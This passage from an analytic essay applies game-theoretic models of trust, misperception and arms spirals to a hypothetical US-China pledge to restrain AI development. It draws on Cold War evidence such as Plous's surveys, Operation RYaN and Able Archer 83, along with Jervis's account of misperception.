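So a government that seriously fears loss of control can have reason to hold back even if it is quite suspicious of its rival, but not if it is almost certain that the rival will defect. In the last section's example, Washington thought that Beijing cared too little about accidents to hold back under any circumstances. That made p zero, which is below any positive threshold.

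Low doubt doesn't guarantee restraint either. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that when both sides choose at the same time, mutual defection remains stable however much they trust each other's motives. Restraint is possible when doubt stays below the limit, but only if each government expects it of the other.

### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of international politics on this calculation in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defined trust as one state's estimate of the chance that another would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state that keeps an agreement only because it fears punishment isn't trustworthy in Kydd's sense, even if it never cheats.

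*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model and then tests it in a laboratory. Each player is either benign, with R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, or hostile, with the values of R and T swapped. Players know their own type but not the other's, so a benign player can't tell whether it is in a stag hunt or facing someone who will defect regardless. For these payoffs, the formula above gives a threshold of one half. Two benign states that each see a 45% chance that the other is benign will therefore end up in conflict, even though neither has reasoned badly.

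Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Kydd's conclusion that tragic spirals between security seekers "are likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts". A rough calculation with the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 supports him. Suppose that governments' suspicions are accurate, so that when they see a 40% chance that a rival is a defecting type, 40% of such rivals are. Suspicion causes a race only if it exceeds one third, so in any group of rivals suspicious enough to race, fewer than two thirds are assurance types. If the two sides' types are independent, fewer than four ninths of the races (44%) are between two assurance types. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the share is at most 1 in 81, because governments tolerate much more doubt and race only when nearly all rivals are defecting types.

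This is a serious argument for taking suspicion at face value. If all we know is that two governments are racing and that their suspicions of each other are accurate, we should expect that at least one of them would defect. But this inference depends on the suspicions being accurate, and a government can misjudge its rival in several ways.

### One-sided, two-sided and second-order errors

Suppose both governments are assurance types with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Washington puts the chance that Beijing is a defecting type at 50%, while Beijing puts the chance that Washington is one at 10% and doesn't know about Washington's suspicion. Washington breaks the pledge and Beijing keeps it, so Washington gets 3 and Beijing gets 0. Washington would have gotten 4 by keeping the pledge, but it may not notice its mistake, since 3 is more than the 2.5 it expected on average.

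If Beijing learns that Washington mistrusts it, it can see that Washington is going to break the pledge. Beijing therefore breaks it too and both get 2, even though Beijing still believes, and may even be sure, that Washington would like to cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky stress this case, writing that "peace requires mutual trust", because one side's mistrust is enough to rule out cooperation when the other side knows about it.

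Beijing acts here on a second-order belief, which is a belief about what Washington believes about Beijing. Such beliefs can be wrong independently of other beliefs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder believes the burglar wants to.

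For the AI pledge, suppose that each government sees only a 5% chance that the other is a defecting type, but Beijing wrongly believes that Washington may be too suspicious to comply. If Beijing puts the chance of this at 35%, it expects a breach with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.35, or about 38%. That is above one third, so Beijing breaks the pledge. Had it put the chance at 29%, it would have kept the pledge. Beijing is mistaken only about what Washington thinks of it, since neither government has misjudged the other's payoffs.

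| Who suspects whom | Washington | Beijing | Payoffs (Washington, Beijing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington suspects Beijing, and Beijing is unaware of it | Breaks | Keeps | 3, 0 |
| Washington suspects Beijing, and Beijing knows it | Breaks | Breaks | 2, 2 |
| Each suspects the other | Breaks | Breaks | 2, 2 |
| Neither suspects, but Beijing thinks that Washington does | Keeps | Breaks | 0, 3 |
| Neither suspects, and each expects the other to comply | Keeps | Keeps | 4, 4 |

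The third row is Plous's perceptual dilemma. Each side's suspicion of the other is enough to produce it, even if neither side knows that it is mistrusted.

A government that misjudges its rival's payoffs can also misjudge how much suspicion the rival will tolerate. Suppose each government puts the chance that the other is a defecting type at 28%, and each knows the other's estimate. Both should keep the pledge, since 28% is less than the one-third doubt that each can tolerate. But suppose Washington makes the earlier mistake of putting Beijing's P at 3.5 instead of 2. It then calculates Beijing's trust threshold as 3.5/4.5, or 78%, and concludes that Beijing can tolerate only 22% doubt. Washington therefore expects Beijing to break the pledge and breaks it first. Its only error is its estimate of P, since it is right that Beijing is an assurance type and right about how much Beijing suspects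 it.

### Why the suspicion confirms itself

In the first row of the table, events could correct the error, because Washington sees Beijing keep a pledge that a defecting type would have broken. Where both sides break the pledge, each sees the defection it feared, so the error persists.

What a breach proves depends on how likely an assurance type was to commit one. If suspicion stands at 0.4 before the breach, and b is the chance that an assurance type would have broken the pledge too, then by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) suspicion afterwards should be

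0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6b)

Suppose each government puts the chance that the other is a defecting type at 0.4, and both know this. Because 0.4 is more than one third, assurance types are as certain to break the pledge as defecting types, so b = 1. The formula then gives 0.4, the same probability Washington started with, so seeing Beijing break the pledge teaches Washington nothing about what Beijing wants.

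An American analyst who thinks an assurance type would break the pledge only one time in five sets b at 0.2. After one breach, his suspicion that Beijing is aggressive rises to 0.77, and a second breach, judged the same way, raises it to 0.94. Beijing hasn't changed between the two calculations. The analyst doesn't see how threatening Washington looks to Beijing, which is a second-order error, so he treats a frightened government's breach as an aggressive government's. The error also has psychological causes, covered in a later section, but anyone who starts from the wrong b will make it even if their arithmetic is unbiased.

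The same misreading can make the other government suspicious too. In the first row of the table, Beijing kept the pledge with a doubt of 10% and saw Washington break it. If Beijing also thinks that an assurance type would do this only one time in five, its doubt rises to 36%, just over the limit. Beijing may then no longer be willing to comply by the time Washington has become more confident in it.

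Two suspicious governments stay trapped even if they reason correctly. A breach is strong evidence of bad intent only if trust was high beforehand, so here it proves nothing. If both governments understand this, each one's suspicion stays at 0.4 and each breaks the next pledge too. Only compliance could lower suspicion, and at 0.4 neither government complies.

### What a single misreading can do

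So far we have assumed that each government sees accurately what the other did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky drop this assumption. In their model, the two sides take turns moving first, and the side that responds sometimes mistakes compliance for a breach, but never a breach for compliance.

Suppose two assurance types have the usual payoffs, each starts with a 10% doubt about the other, and there is a 5% chance of misreading compliance. These illustrative numbers meet the conditions for the result. Moving first makes trust easier because the rival will answer a breach with a breach. The first mover gets 2 by breaking the pledge. If it keeps the pledge, it gets 4 from an assurance type that reads the move correctly and 0 otherwise. It can therefore keep the pledge with a doubt of up to 47%, compared with one third when both sides choose at once.

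Washington goes first and keeps the pledge, but Beijing misreads this as a breach. Beijing's doubt jumps from 10% to 69%, because a breach by a defecting type seems more likely than a rare misreading. Beijing breaks the pledge in reply, and again in the next round, when it goes first. Washington doesn't know about the misreading, so it has to weigh the chance that Beijing is a defecting type against the chance that one of the two governments made a mistake. Its doubt rises to 53%, which is too high for it to keep the pledge, so it breaks the pledge in the third round. This doesn't surprise Beijing. Both governments go on breaking the pledge in every later round, even though both want restraint and have reasoned correctly.

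The two governments stay trapped because Washington can't see that Beijing has misread it. If it could, Washington would understand Beijing's reply as the act of a government that feels cheated, and would go on complying until Beijing read a move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two assurance types in this position eventually settle on cooperation.

The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could therefore be used for more than explaining accidents. If Chinese officials used it to say that they regarded an AI agent's break-in as an attack, Washington would at least know how to interpret Beijing's next move. An ordinary exchange of accusations might partly serve the same purpose, as long as each side believed the other was sincere.

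Two governments can find it hard to agree even on who moved first, as the US and China have over Taiwan. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin said that American policy on Taiwan hadn't changed and that China's had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, blamed supporters of Taiwanese independence and outside forces for altering the status quo. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the exchange as an example of what they call "misunderstanding", where each side is unsure how the other has interpreted its past actions. One of the ministers may also simply have described events wrongly.

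Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model bears on Kydd's claim that tragic conflicts are rare, especially as information improves. Better information makes misreadings less common but more damaging, because a government that rarely misreads its rival will take an apparent breach very seriously. In the model, governments remember only the rival's latest move. They periodically try cooperating again, once enough rounds have passed that an old accident is a plausible explanation for the conflict. With the numbers above, they try every third round, but if the chance of a misreading falls from 5% to 1%, they try only every twelfth. The share of time spent in conflict doesn't approach zero even when misreadings become extremely rare. Washington and Beijing both remember more than the latest move, so this result is better read as a qualification of Kydd's claim than as a forecast.

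### How small doubts can spread without a mistake

In the cases so far, one side had misjudged its rival or misread a move. Baliga and Sjöström show that a pledge can also fail when both sides have accurate beliefs, misread nothing and think the other is very unlikely to be a defecting type. Jervis blamed such arms spirals partly on governments' failure to understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments arm because they understand the spiral perfectly.

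Two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs c, which may include political and moral costs as well as money. A government that builds alone gains an advantage a, and one that is left unarmed while the other builds suffers a loss d, its vulnerability. In the notation used here, R = 0, T = a − c, P = −c and S = −d. Each government knows its own c. It doesn't know the other's, but both know how likely each possible value is. A government that thinks the other will build with probability p does best to build if

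c ≤ (1 − p)a + pd

Suppose a government's cost of building, c, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, with an advantage of 0.05 and a vulnerability of 1.1. Governments with costs below 0.05 are defecting types, which build whatever they expect their rival to do. Each government has a 5% chance of being a defecting type and is otherwise an assurance type. A government with c = 0.5 would build only if it put the chance of its rival building above 43%, so a 5% chance should not lead it to build.

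But some assurance types are only just willing to hold back. If 5% of governments are certain to build, then by the formula every government with a cost below 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.1025 should build as well, which brings the share to 10.25%. Every government can work this out, so each now expects at least a 10.25% chance of facing an armed rival, and the share that builds rises to 15.8%. Each round adds 5% of the last total plus another 5 percentage points. Counting the initial 5% as round one, the share after n rounds is 1.05ⁿ − 1. It passes half in round nine, and by round fifteen every government builds.

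These rounds are steps in reasoning. Both governments can complete them in an afternoon, before either has built anything.

Whether this reasoning leads every government to build depends on the vulnerability and the distribution of possible costs. The table shows how the share of governments that build changes in three cases, all with an advantage of 0.05. In the last column, low costs are rarer because the chance that a government's cost is below c is c² instead of c.

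| Round | Vulnerability 1.1, all costs equally likely | Vulnerability 0.5, all costs equally likely | Vulnerability 1.1, low costs rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 8.3% | 0.28% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 8.9% | 0.28% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 9.1% | 0.28% |
| 15 | 100% | 9.1% | 0.28% |

When vulnerability (d) is 0.5, each new group of builders is less than half the size of the one before, and the spread stops near 9%. This case falls outside the assumptions of Baliga and Sjöström, who set d above the highest possible cost, so that every government would build if it were sure its rival would. At 0.5, half of all governments would prefer to stay unarmed even if they were sure their rival would build.

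The last column keeps to their assumptions. Their test for a complete spread, which they call the multiplier condition, requires F(c) × d to be at least as large as c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is c or less. The test is met when all costs are equally likely but not when low costs are rarer, because too few governments are then close to building for each group to tip the next. Even if the advantage is raised to 0.22, so that about 5% of governments are defecting types to begin with, the spread stops at about 9%. If the test fails, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, since all governments will still build if they all expect everyone else to.

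Under the condition in the first column, about 90% of the resulting arms races (0.95 × 0.95) are between two assurance types. Kydd expects the reverse, and the result holds even though every suspicion is accurate. The models differ because Kydd treats states as either trustworthy or not, and if the untrustworthy ones are rare enough, the rest have no reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström allow every degree of reluctance, so a slightly higher risk will always lead some state to arm.

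They also find that the doubt has to be mutual. If everyone knows Beijing's cost, and it is above 0.1025 in the example, there is a stable outcome in which Beijing holds back and so does Washington, unless Washington is among the 5%. Beijing knows that its risk is small, and Washington knows that Beijing knows this, so the doubt doesn't grow. In the earlier case, one side's mistrust was enough to ruin the pledge because Washington began with a doubt above its limit. Here the initial doubt is tiny, and it can ruin the pledge only if it grows as each side reacts to the other's doubt.

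For an AI pledge, how bad racing would be for each side would depend partly on its leadership's private estimate of how likely it is to lose control of what it builds. Washington might know that Beijing prefers mutual restraint but have little idea by how much. On this account, that uncertainty could be enough for defection to spread. Baliga and Sjöström also show that non-binding talk, one of the ways governments can reveal their payoffs, can stop the spread if defecting types are sufficiently rare.

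### The fear of being surprised

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008 working paper; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010) reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about the value of peace. In its model, two groups repeatedly choose whether to stay peaceful or attack. When both know exactly what peace is worth, it can last as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour. In the notation used here, R only has to exceed T, where R is now the value of lasting peace. The loss a group would suffer in a surprise attack doesn't matter, because the group never expects one.

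That changes when each group has its own slightly imprecise estimate of what peace is worth. A group whose estimate leaves it just willing to stay peaceful must consider that the other group's estimate may be a little lower. If the payoffs are symmetrical, it should put the chance that the other group stays peaceful at about one half. Peace then survives only if R − T is greater than P − S, or equivalently, if the trust threshold is below one half. This holds even when the estimates are almost perfectly precise.

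The payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0 fail this test because R − T is 1, which is less than P − S, which is 2. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs pass easily, with 8 for R − T and 1 for P − S. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the payoffs for two equally capable countries fail at C = 2 and barely pass at C = 3. An agreement can therefore be too fragile to last even if it is a true assurance game and both sides are almost sure that it is. Measures that reduce the harm of being cheated (raising S) help as much as measures that make cheating less attractive.

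Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that when each side has its own estimate of the value of peace, a gap in strength can make peace easier, which complicates the usual advice to keep the two sides level. The stronger side has less to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has less to gain by striking first, though it must still be strong enough to deter an attack. Roussel and colleagues' model suggested the opposite, because its laggard had more reason to cut corners, so it would be rash to draw a lesson about America's lead in chips from either result.

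### The limits of these models

All of these models treat a state as one person with one set of payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge this, and note that extremists in one country might riot to frighten the other country's leader into arming. The assumption fits AI policy less well than it fit warships, because private companies build most AI. When the US government tightened Chinese access to chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing had to decide whether the rule and the AI dialogue reflected a single American aim, and the trust threshold could not help it decide.

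The game also gives each government only two choices, to keep the pledge or break it. A real government could train a model slightly over the limit, delay an inspection or interpret a definition generously. Suspicion may grow more slowly when breaches are small, and a government can test its rival without risking much. But small breaches are also easier to excuse and harder to see, and the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han showed how a small early breach can benefit the side that commits it when a large one wouldn't.

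Every result in this section also assumes that a government that expects its rival to breach does best by breaching too. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that this holds when conflict does the players little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a player who expects aggression is more inclined to back down, as in the game of chicken. A government whose fear of losing control put it above Roussel and colleagues' upper threshold would be in that position, and wrongly expecting its rival to race would not change its behavior.

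People may not reason as they do in the models. In a laboratory experiment, Yoder and Haynes found that benign players cooperated considerably less often than Kydd's model predicts, and that low initial trust did more lasting harm than predicted. The experiment examined how trust builds over two stages, so it doesn't test the single choice described here, but it gives no reason to think that real decision-makers would cooperate more readily than the formulas predict.

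The assumption that both sides know the odds is the hardest to apply to Washington and Beijing. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments know exactly how likely each cost is, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, they know each other's level of suspicion. An insurer can learn such odds by counting claims, but there is only one government in each capital, and neither has faced this decision before. An official who puts the chance of Chinese or American defection at 40% is making a judgement and could defend 20% or 60% about as well. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an estimate of 20% favours keeping the pledge and an estimate of 60% favours breaking it.

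## Did the Cold War superpowers misjudge each other in this way?

The models in the last section take a government's suspicion of its rival as given. In the 1980s Scott Plous, then a psychologist at Stanford, tried to observe that suspicion in a real rivalry. He compared how each superpower ranked the outcomes of the nuclear arms race with how it thought the other ranked them.

### A survey of the Senate

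Game theorists usually modelled the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, checked this against what the two sides said they wanted. He surveyed the US Senate for American views and relied on "surrogate Soviet political elites" for Soviet ones. He also reviewed political declarations from both countries.

He concluded that each side most preferred mutual reductions but thought the other most wanted to arm alone.

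| | What the United States wants most | What the Soviet Union wants most |
|---|---|---|
| By each side's own account | Both reduce | Both reduce |
| As the American side sees it | Both reduce | To arm alone |
| As the Soviet side sees it | To arm alone | Both reduce |

On this evidence, each side understood its own payoffs but misjudged the other's, a situation called the perceptual dilemma.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, added the condition that each side wanted above all to avoid disarming while the other armed. R is then each side's highest payoff and S its lowest, which makes both superpowers assurance types. The definition is less exact about the mistaken belief, because a rival that most wants to arm alone could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. Inspections would have been worth negotiating only in a prisoner's dilemma.

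Plous accepted in 1993 that Soviet and American preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that the perceptual dilemma fitted the later years better. The history of the hydrogen bomb supports his view of the earlier period. American leaders believed that if the Soviets got the weapon first, they would test it and exploit the advantage, and the psychologist Morton Deutsch thinks this belief was probably correct. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have kept building the bomb either way.

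American suspicion may therefore have been accurate in 1950 and persisted after the payoffs that justified it changed. But a survey from the 1980s can't show when that happened.

### Opening with cooperation

Two suspicious governments can stay deadlocked because neither will comply first. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested a way to break the deadlock. His subjects played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. Status Quo matched the subject's moves, while Disarmament Initiatives began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching.

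Status Quo kept subjects competitive in their choices, attitudes and emotions in both games. Disarmament Initiatives led subjects in the perceptual dilemma to cooperate significantly more than those in the prisoner's dilemma.

The logic of the games suggests why. When a player arms out of fear and the opponent matches its moves, the opponent arms too, which seems to confirm the fear. Unearned cooperation is harder to reconcile with the belief that the opponent wants superiority. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the player would rather exploit that cooperation than return it.

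Plous assigned his subjects the game they played, so his experiment shows what might work if two powers were in a perceptual dilemma, but not whether the superpowers were in one. Results about individuals also don't carry over easily to states. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* (1990) treats the step from processes within people to relations among nations as the main unsolved problem for this kind of research. Unlike a laboratory subject, a president who opened with unconditional cooperation would have had to persuade his armed forces and Congress to accept it.

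### Respectable answers and stand-ins

Two governments in a true prisoner's dilemma could have produced the same survey results. A politician who privately wants superiority has good reason to say he prefers mutual reductions, but no reason to hide his belief that the rival wants superiority. If people on both sides answer this way, the survey will seem to show a perceptual dilemma where none exists.

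American senators had such a reason. *Public mood*, an analysis of opinion polls in *Foreign Affairs* before the 1984 election, found that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange and seemed ready for more far-reaching arms control. Some senators had been demanding it for years. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* describes Charles Mathias, a Republican, slamming both hands on the table in 1982 as he told officials that they had produced nothing in 467 days. His anger may well have been sincere, but a questionnaire can't show whether politicians believe the popular things they say.

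Voting records don't settle the question either. In March 1985 the Senate voted 55 to 45 to release money for 21 more MX missiles, each built to carry ten warheads. The vote fits both games, because an assurance type that expects its rival to arm will arm too. It therefore doesn't show that the Senate was insincere in claiming to want mutual reductions above all. Telling the games apart would require a case in which a superpower was confident that the other was holding back.

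The Soviet biological weapons programme looks like a case of a government choosing T over R. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Yet Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. If their superiors thought the same, even this breach may have been partly due to misjudgement.

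The weapons a country builds may also have little to do with what its leaders want. For the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers, analysts and industrial officials. They found that the Soviet arms industry had used its political influence to push more weapons on the armed forces than the forces had asked for. Americans who inferred the Politburo's aims from the number of missiles were therefore partly measuring the industry's influence.

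The Soviet half of the survey is weaker still, because the stand-ins could only report what they thought Soviet leaders wanted, and informed Westerners disagreed about that. In a Cold War paper that the Nautilus Institute put online in 2012, Richard C. Davis noted that nobody in the West had access to the Politburo's deliberations. Some experts thought Moscow wanted arms control to restrain American technology and relieve the Soviet economy. Others thought it wanted a military superiority it could use politically, and counted on the West to tire of the arms race first. A researcher could have got either answer by choosing different stand-ins.

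Direct access to Soviet views came late. Smoke and Kortunov's *Mutual Security* (1991) was a joint study by Brown University and an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had changed what Soviet scholars could safely say, so the book is poor evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev's government wanted in the 1970s.

Surveys of outsiders, who had less reason to flatter either side, give Plous mixed support. For a study published in 1990, researchers put the question to Australian federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups. The respondents saw a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual dilemma, and often regarded both superpowers as aggressive. Plous later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the two leaderships' preferences, and presented their answers as further evidence for his model.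 Neither result is decisive, because outsiders judged the superpowers mostly by their conduct, and governments in an arms race behave much the same whether they are motivated by fear or greed.

Some analysts deny that the superpowers misunderstood each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that supports nuclear modernisation, disputes the claim that the Soviet Union armed because the United States did. The institute (2026) also argues that rivals arm because of hostile political goals and use arms control to gain advantages. The size of the arsenals gives this view some support. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and had shrunk by roughly a quarter by 1986, when the Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000. But this comparison makes the United States look more restrained than it was, because over the same period it fitted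 its long-range missiles with several warheads each.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* made a related complaint that American journalists described Soviet behaviour over Poland as that of an ordinary superpower defending its interests. An analyst can indeed misjudge a rival by assuming that it shares his own preferences. Hawks can make the same mistake if they assume that a rival would use superiority as they would. Better evidence of Soviet preferences comes from what Soviet leaders wrote and did when they weren't addressing the West.

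### The search for an American first strike

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the new US administration was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began a joint search for evidence, called Operation RYaN after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack.

Western governments learned of it from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. In February 1983 Moscow instructed the London station to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government ministries and unusual drives for blood donors. Gordievsky later said that his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming. They still reported what Moscow had asked for, and the reports alarmed Moscow further.

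By the reasoning in the last section, this evidence should have counted for almost nothing, because civil servants work late in peacetime too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, which is an error about its actions. In RYaN, mistrust led to misperception by determining which actions the KGB looked for and how it interpreted them.

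The KGB also used a computer model that scored Soviet strength against a fixed American score of 100. According to a later American intelligence review, Soviet leaders regarded 60 as safe, and by 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The model measured capability, but Soviet leaders used it to judge whether Washington would attack. That inference assumes that the United States would strike once it was strong enough.

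American conduct in 1983 did little to calm them. In March, President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and, two weeks later, announced a programme to build missile defences. Soviet planners could see such a shield as preparation for a first strike, because it would be most useful against a retaliation already weakened by that strike. The United States was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which might leave Moscow only minutes of warning. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

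From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which officers rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland placed some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Gordievsky reported that Moscow also sent its stations in Western Europe an urgent telegram mistakenly reporting an alert at American bases. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response. The exercise ended on schedule.

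Historians have found no sign that Reagan or his advisers were considering a surprise attack. If Soviet leaders believed the Americans were considering one, they greatly overestimated the United States' temptation payoff (T).

### How serious was the fear?

American intelligence analysts at first judged, in an estimate of May 1984, that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war, and that the alarm in Soviet statements served political ends such as turning Western Europeans against the Pershing missiles. Their suspicion was reasonable, because a government that wants its rival to disarm gains by sounding afraid and can easily sound afraid without being so.

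In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It thought the Soviet fear had probably been genuine and the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. Its report became public only in 2015 and revived the belief that Able Archer had brought the world close to war.

The historian Simon Miles challenged that belief in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using archives from the former Soviet bloc. He found that RYaN was still being assembled in 1983 and that Soviet intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. The records show no panic among the Soviet leadership.

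These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. The RYaN instructions were secret, so Moscow can't have written them to impress the West. They are good evidence that Soviet leaders thought an American first strike was possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone expected one that November. A government that remembered the German surprise attack of June 1941 might have wanted this kind of warning system whatever it thought of Reagan, and the KGB stood to gain from a threat that only it could detect. The air alert could have reflected fear or ordinary caution. On balance, there is a strong case that Soviet leaders long overestimated American aggressiveness, but it is doubtful that the superpowers came close to war in 1983.

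Washington seems to have made a matching error. Hines and colleagues concluded from their interviews that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how much the prospect of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. The May 1984 estimate fits this pattern if the Soviet fear was real, since its drafters found it hard to believe that anyone could be so afraid of the United States. Their error would then have been second-order, a mistake about what Moscow believed Washington wanted.

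### What changed under Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan had begun to correct that error a week after Able Archer. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so defense minded, so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the two peoples' common interests. He had not fully changed his mind, though. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, Reagan asked his national security adviser later that year whether Soviet leaders could really believe that America would attack, and said he didn't see how they could.

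His new view of Soviet fear was not enough to produce an agreement without a change in Moscow, where Gorbachev took office in March 1985. In January 1986 Anatoly Chernyaev, soon to be his foreign policy aide, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race no matter what. Chernyaev thought Gorbachev saw no risk in this, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely.

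This new belief about American aims also changes the calculation in the last section. If the United States would not attack a weaker Soviet Union, being cheated is less disastrous, so S rises. With the illustrative payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, raising S from 0 to 1.5 lowers the trust threshold from 67% to 33%. A leader with those payoffs could comply even if he thought the other side was more likely than not to cheat.

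Other payoffs were probably changing too. Military spending consumed a large part of a stagnant Soviet economy, which made mutual restraint more valuable and a continued arms race more costly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the next month Gorbachev said on television that the accident showed what an abyss nuclear war would open. He valued military superiority less than his predecessors had, and a new leader can change a state's payoffs even if no one misread the old ones.

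The order of events helps to separate these explanations. Gorbachev often made concessions first, but if only American beliefs had changed, Soviet concessions should have followed American ones. He stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and held off for about eighteen months while the United States went on testing. In the December 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, he agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in return for 846 American ones. A year later he announced a cut of half a million troops without asking for anything in exchange. So the larger change was in the Soviet leadership, whose payoffs and view of the United States both shifted, while American beliefs adjusted slowly. In 1987 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, was still arguing that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space to rebuild Soviet strength.

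The test moratorium was close to the opening move that Plous had tried in his laboratory, but Washington did not reciprocate. Gates's suspicion also had some basis, because the secret biological weapons programme continued under Gorbachev. That the same government was sincere about missiles while cheating on biological weapons is a reason not to treat the Soviet Union as a single type.

So the evidence supports a narrower claim than Plous made. Each superpower exaggerated the other's willingness to attack, at least by the early 1980s. It is less clear that each also wrongly believed the other preferred one-sided armament to mutual reductions. Americans seem to have made this mistake about Gorbachev after 1986, but nobody has shown that the two sides made it about each other in Brezhnev's time.

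### What carries over to AI

The weakness in Plous's survey would affect any similar poll on AI. If American and Chinese officials each say they favour limits but doubt that the other side does, they may be describing a perceptual dilemma or giving the respectable answer. Wording also matters. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used variations of a fictional war with Iran to study attitudes to nuclear weapons, and found that people's preferences depended heavily on context. Answers about a hypothetical AI pledge are unlikely to be more stable.

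RYaN shows that indicators can mislead an intelligence service. Governments ordered the missiles of the Cold War, even if Soviet factories sometimes pushed for more orders. But private companies build most advanced AI, largely for customers, so the number of data centres and the size of new models would grow even if neither government cared about military advantage. An intelligence service that counted these as signs of hostile intent would keep finding more of them, even if the rival had no such intent. It could also make the reverse mistake and miss a military programme hidden inside a commercial boom.

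The military value of AI is much less clear than that of a warhead. By the 1980s both superpowers knew roughly what their weapons would do, and Plous could assume that each side at least knew its own preferences. A government that can't tell whether a lead in AI would decide a war or merely improve its logistics may have no settled value for T. It may then infer the value of a lead from its rival's behaviour, and race because the rival seems to know more than it does.

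Nuclear weapons also endangered both sides, but mainly if someone used them. Both superpowers built thousands of them and survived. With advanced AI, the fear is that developers could lose control of a system just by building or running it. Leaders who believe this have less to gain from breaking a pledge unilaterally than Brezhnev had from an extra missile. But this danger is still largely a forecast, so each government may doubt that the other believes in it, whereas after Hiroshima neither superpower had to doubt that the other understood what nuclear weapons could do.

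## Why would a government overrate its rival's wish to defect?

Robert Jervis explained mistakes like the KGB's in Operation RYaN several years before the operation began. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that a government knows it has no plan to attack and assumes its rival knows this too. When the rival arms, the government sees no defensive reason for it and concludes that the rival is ambitious. If the rival is arming out of fear, it makes the same mistake about the government's response.

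Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way in 1949, when he defended the North Atlantic Treaty before a Senate committee. He said any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should recall the biblical warning that the guilty flee when nobody pursues. On that view, a Soviet complaint about the treaty was practically an admission of guilt. A government that can't imagine frightening anyone is also prone to the error described earlier, of mistaking a breach made out of fear for an act of aggression.

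Jervis also held that people fit new information to what they already believe. During a truce in Vietnam in 1967, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of continued aggression, although the United States was itself sending in more troops and supplies. Jervis did not consider this wholly irrational, since nobody can interpret an ambiguous act without some prior belief. But officials make an error if they then cite their interpretation as new evidence for the belief that produced it.

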